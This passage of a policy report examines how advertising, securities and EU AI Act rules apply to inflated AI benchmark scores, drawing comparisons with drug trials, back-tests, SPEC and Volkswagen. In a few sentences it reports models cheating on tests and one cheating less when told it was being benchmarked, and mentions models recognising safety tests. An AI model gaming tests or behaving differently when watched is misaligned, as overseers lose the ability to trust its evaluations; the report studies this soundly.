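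The duty to disclose the method would matter a great deal for a claim of this kind. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 outputs, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no such error. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A company that had checked only 1,000 outputs and found no such error could support a rate below about 0.3%, 300 times higher. Customers could work this out if they knew how many outputs the company had checked and what it counted as severe.

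This duty binds only Pieces. If it bound every developer, benchmark tables would be much more informative. Northfield, for example, would have to disclose whether Larch had one attempt per task or five, and perhaps that its score was the best of 27. But the duty applies only to metrics a company advertises, so developers would still not have to disclose benchmarks they ran and left out.

### Regulators in 2026

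In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total. The FTC alleged that they had falsely claimed to offer a marketing service that used AI and "active listening". The case was about whether the service did what the firms claimed at all, so it has little bearing on how accurately a company must describe a real test result.

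A month later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official called the investigation industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), in early October the FTC was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and planned to seek information from the companies and from METR. News reports had not identified the conduct under investigation, and the FTC had made no finding against anyone. The stated concern was danger to consumers, so the investigation may not involve benchmark scores.

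The FTC has also focused on other AI issues. In July it proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they alter a model's output to comply with state AI laws, as Law360 reported in *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government should not decide what is true, and they want the agency to return to protecting consumers. A company with an inflated benchmark score faces some risk from the FTC, but there is no sign that such scores are a priority.

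### What investors have to prove

Investors who buy or sell securities, such as shares, can also sue over false statements. The main fraud rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, issued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An investor must prove that the defendant made a material misstatement or misleading omission, either recklessly or with intent to deceive, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, given other public information.

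To find recklessness in these cases, US appeal courts generally require an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading investors that the speaker knew about or could hardly have missed. A company that does what all its competitors do can therefore argue in its defence that it has not departed far from ordinary care.

In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission can violate the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Northfield could therefore stay silent about three bad benchmark results if it made no claims about Larch's performance. Its defense would be weaker if it left them out while announcing that Larch leads "across coding benchmarks".

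The law is stricter when a company offers shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions in that statement, even if it did not know about them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, which gives them a reason to ask how the company obtained its benchmark scores.

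| | Advertising (FTC Act) | Fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Share offering (section 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding counts | A reasonable member of the target audience | A reasonable investor | A reasonable investor |
| Intent or recklessness | Not required | Required | Not required for the company |
| Evidence needed before the claim | Yes | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| Financial loss | Not required | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | The company can reduce damages by proving another cause |

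Companies can also use puffery as a defence when investors sue. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague optimism because they hold that no reasonable investor relies on it. A 1995 law also protects forecasts if the company identifies them as forecasts and gives meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false. The law does not protect forecasts made in connection with a company's first public offering.

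### The suit over Gemini 3.5 Pro

In October 2026, Chris Stewart, a shareholder who wants to represent other investors, sued Google's parent company, Alphabet. The case concerns what a developer must reveal about unfavourable internal results. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) summarises the complaint. No court has tested the allegations.

At a conference on 19 May, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "showing great improvements" and would be released the next month. On 3 June he told investors that Google expected to release it that month. Stewart alleges that Pichai and the chief financial officer failed to disclose that the model "was delivering disappointing training results" that would delay it considerably.

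On 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months late. It added that Google had changed the training data late in June and that the results were disappointing. Alphabet's Class A shares fell 4.4% that day. According to the complaint, Reuters reported in September that Google no longer planned to release the model.

The dates weaken Stewart's case because the only setback identified in the complaint came after both of Pichai's statements. The complaint cites no source for its claim that the trouble had started earlier. To survive a motion to dismiss, an investor must allege facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, and normally must do so before they can demand the company's internal records. Google's training logs might show when the trouble started, but Stewart may never see them. The FTC, by contrast, can demand records before it decides whether to sue.

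"Great improvements" is also vague enough that a court may call it puffery, and the June date was a forecast. A benchmark score would be easier to challenge because it is a specific statement about a test already run.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have since widened the case. Glancy Law's *Alphabet Inc* (2026) extends the period covered to 28 October and adds an allegation that Alphabet concealed how AI-powered searches were reducing its revenue. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after the October results, so most of the claimed losses may now have little to do with Gemini's training.

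If a court let the original claim proceed, it would accept that disappointing model results can be material to investors. But the alleged harm came from a late product, and investors might care much less about a slightly inflated score on a product that arrived on time.

### Benchmark scores in share offerings

The stricter prospectus rule could soon apply to benchmark scores. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed paperwork in June to sell shares to the public. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* still speculated about how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the risk sections of their offering documents. Investors could not yet tell whether the companies would quote benchmark scores or warn that such scores may be unreliable.

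Analysts use benchmark scores when they value AI companies. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) supports a high rating for Anthropic's competitive position partly by comparing Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.5's 58.6%. It describes SWE-bench Pro as the benchmark most correlated with real-world coding performance, although OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A court could treat such reports as evidence that investors care about benchmarks.

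The same analysis also supports the opposite view. It concludes that "the moat is not the benchmark" and gives more weight to sales of Anthropic's coding tool. Customers may think similarly. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision-makers in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). A ten-point gap on a major coding benchmark could well be material, but it would be hard to argue that a half-point gap was, unless the company had heavily promoted being first.

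A warning in the prospectus would protect a company only if it were accurate. A separate lawsuit over Alphabet's June 2026 share offerings alleges that the company described problems with innovation and technology spending as possibilities when they were already happening. EconoTimes' *Rosen Law Firm Announces Alphabet Class Action Over June 2026 Offerings* (2026) notes that these allegations, too, are unproven. By the same reasoning, a developer that had already found test questions in its training data could not safely tell investors only that contamination "may" affect its scores.

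### Both tests applied to a launch table

Suppose Northfield launches its model, Larch, on a page headed "The most accurate coding model". A table below the heading shows that Larch scored 74% on 500 coding tasks and its closest rival, Alder, scored 72%. The page does not mention that Larch's score is the best of 27 variants. Luck may account for up to about 4 points of that score, so Larch may be less accurate than Alder.

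The FTC would have a good case against Northfield. The heading is an express claim, so the FTC would presume it was material. Northfield has evidence that one variant scored 74% on these tasks, but the heading also presents Larch as more accurate than its rivals. An uncorrected best-of-27 score with a 2-point lead does not support that comparison. The FTC could argue that the claim was unsubstantiated without proving that Larch was worse. Removing the heading would help Northfield, although many readers would draw the same conclusion from the table.

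A shareholder would find it much harder to prove fraud. Northfield's executives may not have known about the 27 variants, and those who did may have believed that readers expect developers to pick their best one. The shareholder would also have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, and a 2-point difference in the score is unlikely to cause a fall. If the company knew that Larch had memorised the tasks and published the score anyway, the evidence of intent would be far stronger, but the shareholder would still have to prove a loss.

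If Northfield reprinted the heading and table in its prospectus, investors would no longer need to prove what its executives knew. The dispute would mostly be about whether a reasonable investor would care. A careful lawyer would probably tell Northfield to leave the table out or state how it chose the variant.

### Expert buyers, true scores and footnotes

Northfield would first argue that its customers are experts. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a trained audience by what that audience knows, as with drug advertisements for doctors. Software engineers may know that developers choose flattering settings, and they can try Larch on their own code before spending much on it. The FTC is also cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate.

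This defence works better for a technical report than for a launch page that anyone may read. Few subscribers could tell from ordinary use whether a model solves 70% or 74% of coding tasks. Even an expert buyer can't correct for facts that the developer did not disclose, such as how many variants it tested. Texas pursued Pieces even though the company sold its software to hospitals, which have plenty of expert staff.

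The second defence is that every score is true. This would defeat an allegation that Northfield invented its results, but a true statement can still deceive if it omits something readers need to understand it. The FTC does not require advertisers to disclose everything useful, and what they must disclose depends on what they claim. Northfield has little to explain if it writes "one of our variants scored 74% on this test", but much more if it claims to have the most accurate model. Many benchmark scores hold only for certain users or under certain conditions, and FTC advice from 2023, summarised by Law360, warned that a claim with such limits may be deceptive.

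Footnotes are the best of the three defences when they are clear, but their value depends on what they correct. The FTC made this distinction in a case against Litton Industries, which advertised its microwave ovens with a survey of independent service technicians. Litton disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies it had authorised. The FTC found this inadequate because the disclosure contradicted the headline's description of who had taken part. But it allowed Litton to use fine print to say that the technicians serviced Litton and at least one other brand, because that qualification had limited relevance.

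By analogy, a developer that ran only 477 of 500 tasks could probably disclose this in a small note, unless the missing tasks could reverse the models' ranking. A note is less likely to be enough if the scores came from a model that customers cannot buy. On this reasoning, the single word "experimental" in Meta's Llama 4 launch statement would be a weak disclosure, although no regulator has ruled on it. A link to a 200-page model report is even weaker if the launch page gives the wrong impression.

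### How much the settlements prove

Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces all settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive or how much evidence they should have had. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is a much lower standard than proof. Its orders bind only the companies named in them. Other developers can learn from the settlements what attracts a regulator's attention, but courts do not have to follow them.

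These cases were also comparatively easy to bring. Workado's advertised accuracy was 45 points above the test result, and IntelliVision's claim conflicted with a public ranking. The gain from picking the best of 27 variants is far smaller, and a regulator would need the developer's logs and a statistician to prove it. A company with billions of dollars at stake would also have more reason to fight than Workado had, and its experts would testify that everyone in the field reports scores this way.

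## Historical comparison with drug trials, investment returns and hardware tests

Drug companies, investment advisers and computer makers used to publish flattering results and omit others, or tune a product to its test. Each group now faces rules against some of this conduct. Their histories are evidence of how a tolerated practice becomes a breach and how well the rules work.

### Drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance which trials it will rely on and what each will measure, then submit the results, good or bad. For decades, companies had no duty to share those results with doctors, who learned about drugs from medical journals.

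*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with published journal articles.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
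| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The articles also made the drugs' average effect look 32% larger than in the FDA's data. Journals presented 11 trials as positive even though the researchers had found no significant effect on the outcome they had planned to measure. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, two played it down, and all 11 highlighted a more favourable one. A developer does much the same if it picks its headline benchmark after seeing the scores.

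Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the negative trials or journals had rejected them. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine were completely unpublished. Another 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and those articles rarely gave the individual result that mattered. An average over several benchmarks can similarly hide a poor score.

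Legal pressure had begun before the 2008 study. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud, alleging it had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children. The company denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million to settle and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced they would reject any trial whose researchers had not registered it publicly before enrolling patients.

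In 2007, Congress made it a legal duty to register most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest stage. Each trial has a responsible party, who must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and normally report results within a year of finishing. The fine for missing the deadline can reach $10,000 a day.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials covered by the law had reported results on time, and 64% had reported them at all. The FDA had not fined anyone by then, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021.

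Reporting still improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the average effect by half as much. The results suggest that a poorly enforced rule can do some good, although four drugs of one type are a small sample and other things had changed besides registration.

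### Investment returns

An investment adviser can back-test a trading strategy by applying it to past prices and calculating what it would have earned. The danger is that the adviser already knows what those prices did. Suppose a firm back-tests 1,000 unrelated strategies over ten years. None has real merit, but luck typically makes each one's yearly return differ from the market's by 10 percentage points. The best will appear to have beaten the market by about 10 points a year. This is the same winner's curse that affects choosing the best of many model variants.

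A firm that hand-picks its performance reports real returns, but only the good ones. It might show its three best accounts out of 20, or start a chart on the day the market hit bottom.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long dealt with back-tests and partial lists of holdings mainly by requiring disclosure. *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) says the SEC considered that a back-test could mislead unless the adviser explained the limits of hindsight. SEC staff also accepted a partial list of an adviser's holdings if, among other conditions, it included equal numbers of the best and worst performers, with at least five of each. A benchmark table built that way would include as many of a model's worst results as its best, which would make it very different from the tables AI companies publish.

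The marketing rule, which the SEC adopted in December 2020 and began to enforce in November 2022, is stricter. It prohibits advisers from including or excluding results unfairly, as Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020) explains. Most advertised returns must cover the past one, five and ten years, so a firm can't show only a flattering period. Advisers may advertise hypothetical performance, including back-tests, only if they have procedures to ensure the figures are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals.

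That condition generally rules out advertising back-tests to the public. WilmerHale's *Ongoing SEC Marketing Rule Enforcement Sweep Results in Charges Against Investment Advisers* (2023) quotes the SEC's reasoning that an adviser can't form expectations about the finances of a mass audience. The SEC also cited evidence that many clients would struggle to judge such figures. In one survey, 56% of people answered fewer than half of the finance questions correctly, yet 65% rated their own investing knowledge as high.

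In September 2023 the SEC charged nine investment advisers with advertising hypothetical performance on their websites without having the required procedures in place. SEC (2023) announced penalties totaling $850,000, from $50,000 to $175,000 per adviser. The advisers neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the performance figures came from model portfolios and from back-tests on data from before the strategies' launch. The SEC did not have to show that any of the calculations were wrong, because advertising the figures without the procedures was itself the violation.

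InvestmentNews' *Five firms hit in SEC marketing rule sweep* (2024) reports that five more firms settled the following April for a combined $200,000. The 14 firms in these sweeps are about one in a thousand of SEC-registered advisers. The sweeps show that the SEC enforces the rule, but not that most advisers obey it.

Under a similar rule for AI, Northfield could show its best-of-27 score to an expert buyer who understood how the company had chosen it, but adding a footnote would not be enough to allow the score on a public launch page.

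### A compiler that recognised its test

Computer makers use benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, to compare processors. Its CPU 2017 benchmarks are real programs supplied as source code. The tester uses a compiler to turn this code into runnable software, so a better compiler can raise the score on the same processor.

SPEC (2020) requires anything that speeds up its CPU 2017 benchmarks to also speed up a wider class of programs. It admitted that it was sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate improvement from one aimed only at its tests.

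On the results page for an xFusion server, SPEC (2023) explains that it ruled against an Intel compiler because the compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to make a change of "narrow applicability". The benchmark was xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimisation. It left the existing ones in its database "for historical reference", with a note explaining the ruling.

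TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* reports about 2,600 annotated results and attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates the effect on overall scores at less than 10%. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so making one of them 50% faster raises the score by only about 4%.

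ServeTheHome also notes that Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler before SPEC added the notes. The ruling therefore came too late for anyone who had already bought a server because of those scores. xFusion, not Intel, had run the test and submitted the result. A company can break a benchmark's rules through a supplier's product, as Northfield could by buying training data that contains test questions.

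SPEC has since made its rule more precise. SPEC (2026) released a new set of 52 benchmarks in May, and its rules prohibit "benchmark specials", meaning methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC test that they would not reasonably apply to independent programs. Examples include methods that recognise a benchmark by name or depend on information that could only have come from it. A company can defend a method by showing that it makes at least one independent, real-world program more than 1.75% faster. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC must use its judgement.

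Several of SPEC's other rules deal with practices that are common in AI:

| Practice | SPEC's rule |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of several runs | Report the median of three runs or the slower of two |
| Tuning settings separately for each benchmark | Allowed, but the tester must also disclose a score with common settings for the whole suite |
| Testing a version that customers can't get | The components must be generally available within set time limits |
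| Keeping the details private | Any SPEC member may request the full result file, and all members must be able to see it within ten working days |
| Putting the caveat in a footnote | Each estimated score must have "est." or "estimated" beside it |

SPEC expressly allows a form of test-set tuning, in which testers experiment with compiler settings until they find the fastest. It has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. Competitors do much of the checking, since they have the expertise and a motive to find fault.

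### Phones that sped up for benchmark apps

Testers found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone, released in 2013, contained code that detected popular benchmark apps and raised a processor's speed from 480 to 532 MHz while those apps ran, according to 9to5Google's *Samsung will have to pay Galaxy S4 owners $10* (2019). TechSpot reported Samsung's reply that the phone's normal maximum was 533 MHz and that the phone lowered the speed for certain games to prevent an overload.

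Daniel Norcia, who had bought an S4 in its first week on sale, sued Samsung on behalf of other buyers. His claim that Samsung had made false statements failed at an early stage. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order re Defendants' Motions to Stay and Dismiss* that programming a phone is not a statement to consumers. Reviewers had published the scores, and Norcia had not alleged that Samsung itself said anything false about them.

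Norcia's claim that Samsung had wrongly kept silent survived. Samsung argued that it had to disclose only safety problems. The same court disagreed in a 2018 ruling, *Order re Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, because speed is central to what a smartphone does. It held that a buyer could sue over Samsung's failure to disclose the alleged manipulation. At that stage the court had to assume that Norcia's allegations were true, and the parties settled before anyone proved them.

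News reports valued the settlement at $13.4 million, but most of that was an expert's estimate of the value of an order governing Samsung's future conduct. The judge refused to count that estimate when setting the lawyers' fees. Midpage's *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC* (2021) gives the cash fund as $2.8 million for about 367,000 Californian buyers, who could claim up to $10 each. Up to $1.1 million of the fund went to fees and costs. The court gave final approval to the settlement in July 2021, eight years after the phone went on sale.

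The two rulings help clarify when a developer might be liable for a leaderboard score. A developer that publishes its own score makes a statement that a buyer can challenge directly. If it instead enters a specially tuned variant on someone else's leaderboard, it may say nothing to buyers. The Samsung case suggests that it could still be liable, at least in California, if it hides a fact central to what the product does.

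### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back in normal driving, when they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements, and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. US courts also sent an engineer and a manager to prison.

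Neither the practice nor the prohibition was new. Seven makers of heavy diesel engines had paid $83.4 million in civil penalties to settle similar allegations in 1998, but the settlement evidently did not deter Volkswagen.

Volkswagen's software made the car behave differently in the test than on the road, whereas a model tested on a contaminated benchmark works the same way in the test and in use. If Larch has memorised GPQA questions, it will give a customer who asks one of them the same answer it gave in the test. Its score is misleading because those questions no longer represent the ones it hasn't seen.

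Volkswagen needed a government certificate to sell each model of car, and US law specifically banned software that defeated the emissions test, but a developer doesn't need a particular GPQA score to sell a language model. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the software on purpose, and its employees then lied to regulators and destroyed evidence, whereas test questions can get into training data without anyone noticing.

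A developer would come much closer to Volkswagen's conduct if it trained a model to recognise a regulator's safety test and act more cautiously while taking it. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less in the experiment when told it was taking a benchmark, which suggests that a model can behave in roughly this way. But nobody has shown that Anthropic intended this, and intent was essential to the case against Volkswagen.

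### From tolerated practice to breach

In each of these fields, outsiders had come to rely on the results. Doctors prescribed drugs based on journal articles, and regulators allowed cars on the road because of a test. Customers, investors and governments already rely on AI benchmark scores too.

Outsiders could catch phone and car manufacturers cheating by measuring their products under different conditions, so buyers did not need a record of the manufacturers' attempts. Retesting does not expose selective reporting. Repeating a successful antidepressant trial would not have revealed the 22 trials that nobody published. Turner and colleagues could count those only because companies had registered their trials with the FDA before knowing the results.

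Likewise, only a record made at the time can show which variants an AI developer discarded and which benchmarks it abandoned. Even SPEC's result files cover only the runs a company made public.

Someone must also be responsible for the result. US law requires a responsible party for each drug trial, the SEC's rule binds the registered adviser, and SPEC holds the tester to its rules. If no person or company is named as responsible for a misleading AI score, the data supplier, the team that ran the test and the marketing department could each blame the others.

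The evidence on whether penalties deter misconduct is mixed. Reporting of drug trials improved although the FDA fined nobody, perhaps because researchers feared that journals would reject unregistered trials. Diesel manufacturers cheated on emissions tests even though they had already seen competitors pay millions. A small but likely sanction may deter more than a large but unlikely one, though five cases are too few to establish that.

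These cases are also a biased sample, because each ended in a rule or a penalty. Many psychologists have admitted to selective reporting, and no regulator stepped in. This may be because outsiders rely less on their results, since few people buy a product because of a psychology paper, but a list of fields that did get rules can't prove that.

### Limits of the comparison

A drug remains the same compound for decades, so a trial result that arrives a year late is still useful to doctors. But a year after a language model's launch, its developer may have replaced it twice. Tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within months, so a developer that had registered a plan to use it might have had good reason to switch tests. A register for AI would therefore need deadlines of days or weeks, and a way to record why a developer had done so.

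Benchmark attempts are also harder to count than drug trials. A drug trial takes months and needs patients' consent, so a company is unlikely to run one unintentionally or lose track of it. A developer may score a model hundreds of times during training, often automatically. Few people would read a register of every score, but if developers had to report only "final" tests, they could call the unfavourable ones preliminary.

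Processor testing is more like AI benchmarking, because the products change quickly and tests are easy to repeat. SPEC leaves most preliminary runs unregulated and sets strict conditions for the scores that companies publish. But SPEC owns and licenses its benchmarks, so users have to accept its rules, whereas anyone can download MMLU and publish a score without accepting similar ones.

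## The text of the new AI evaluation rules

Governments have begun to regulate how companies test AI models, but the rules mostly cover tests of whether a model could contribute to a disaster, such as a biological attack. If Northfield's model, Larch, is advanced enough, the company must be ready to explain to the European Union how it tested Larch's hacking skills. It usually doesn't have to explain how it got the coding score on its launch page. General advertising and securities law still covers that score.

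### The EU's code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Providers of models capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm have extra duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

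Much of the detail on how to evaluate a model is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe the code as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but add that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties.

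Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta had not signed by May 2026 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta must still obey the Act, and the Commission has said that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

### How the code treats each practice

Signatories commit to testing for systemic risks with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. External validity means the results are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

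Contamination and test-set tuning are failures of internal validity. Under the code, a developer may show internal validity by keeping test data out of training, for example by separating training and test sets and respecting canary strings. The developer may also show it by using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, repeating tests under different conditions and inspecting transcripts in detail.

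The code's methods for showing internal validity are examples rather than requirements, because the list begins with "e.g." and not "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. A signatory that ignored canary strings would not automatically have broken the code, but it would need another way to show that leaked questions had not affected its results. The commitments on reporting and elicitation are firmer.

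| Practice | Relevant text in the code | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test questions | Prevent the use of test data in training | Example |
| Reporting a lucky score | Use large samples, significance tests and repeated runs | Example |
| Leaving transcripts unread | Inspect transcripts in detail | Example |
| Omitting unfavourable results | Report all results relevant to understanding systemic risks | Commitment |
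| Hiding the test conditions | Describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation | Commitment |
| Making little effort in a safety test | Use state-of-the-art elicitation | Commitment |
| Gaming a leaderboard | Nothing specific | |

Public leaderboards appear in the code only as one way for a developer to monitor its model after release.

The code leaves less room than the US research-misconduct rules for the defence that everyone does the same. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most capable models currently accept as best, which is close to industry custom. But signatories commit to evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Tuning safety tests on the questions a company reports would therefore fall short of the code even if every company did it.

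A developer can show reproducibility by pointing to successful peer review or independent reruns, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of its test data, code and documentation. It therefore doesn't have to publish the questions, which would risk contaminating later models.

### What the AI Office receives

Before releasing a model, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a report on it. The report must include all relevant results, which is the closest any of these rules comes to a ban on selective reporting. If Northfield ran four hacking tests on Larch and one gave an alarming result, it could not report only the other three. A signatory must also compare scores across model versions and test settings.

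It's less clear whether Northfield would have to report the variants it discarded during development. The code's definition of a model concentrates on versions that are the most advanced, have the fewest safeguards or are in wide use, and a discarded variant might be none of these.

The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples will show an official what a test was like, but they will often miss cheating. Even if a model cheats 14.1% of the time, the rate that the UK's AISI measured for GPT-5.4, five samples will contain no cheating nearly half of the time. Signatories must also include any transcript that materially affects how a reader would understand a risk, but they can do this only if they have looked for such transcripts.

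Signatories publish a summary of the report only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must send the AI Office an interim report that justifies the release but need not document every evaluation.

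Signatories also commit to keeping a detailed description of these evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after release. So an investigator could ask for a record of tests that a company ran years earlier, much as the FDA's files let researchers count unpublished drug trials. Unlike a trial register, though, the record isn't public, and the code doesn't require developers to specify each test before seeing the results.

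### Protection against scores that are too low

The code covers elicitation in detail because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Developers must use methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, such as adjusting the computing budget, adding tools, improving prompts and fine-tuning. They must at least match what relevant attackers could get out of the model, and give it at least the tools that ordinary users will probably have.

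Under the code, the testing team also needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower the score. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company that gave its testers much less time would need to justify it.

Most of these provisions guard against underestimating what a model can do, whereas a launch page is more likely to overstate it. A rule written for safety tests therefore can't be applied to marketing without changes.

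### Outside evaluators and their questions

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for its finances, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition doesn't specify what share of its income an evaluator can earn from one developer before it counts as dependent.

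Testing can cause contamination, because an evaluator who sends private questions to a model on the developer's servers also gives the developer a copy. Signatories therefore commit not to undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluator's express permission. If they keep this promise, evaluators can reuse a private test on the next model.

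The wording is looser for researchers who get free access to a model after its release. The developer may store and analyse their results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it may not train on their inputs or outputs without permission. So Northfield could read a researcher's questions and learn what the test covers without training on them. An evaluator would also struggle to verify either promise, because the developer controls the servers and the logs.

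The European Commission has a stronger safeguard when it evaluates a model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. It may also demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

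The code also limits how far developers can suppress findings by researchers who test a released model. A developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

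Some developers have made their own agreements with evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A company might regard its prompts or token budget as confidential. If those were redacted, readers would know that an outsider had examined the test but might be unable to judge the benchmark score.

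### A lighter route for models that score no higher

The code requires less of a developer whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

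A new model qualifies for the lighter route on a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, to expect a material increase in risk.

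For that risk, the developer then does not have to use outside evaluators or give researchers free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but here a low score saves them time and money.

Contamination can make this comparison misleading. Suppose Northfield's old model could solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks without leaked answers, but scored 60% because some had leaked. Larch, trained on cleaner data, scores 58%. Larch would appear no more dangerous than the old model, although it is better at hacking.

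If Larch and the old model were equally able and the benchmarks' errors were independent, Larch would have only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher on all five benchmarks, ignoring ties. An equally safe model will therefore usually need the margin of error to qualify, and the code doesn't define "negligible". The code also allows minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

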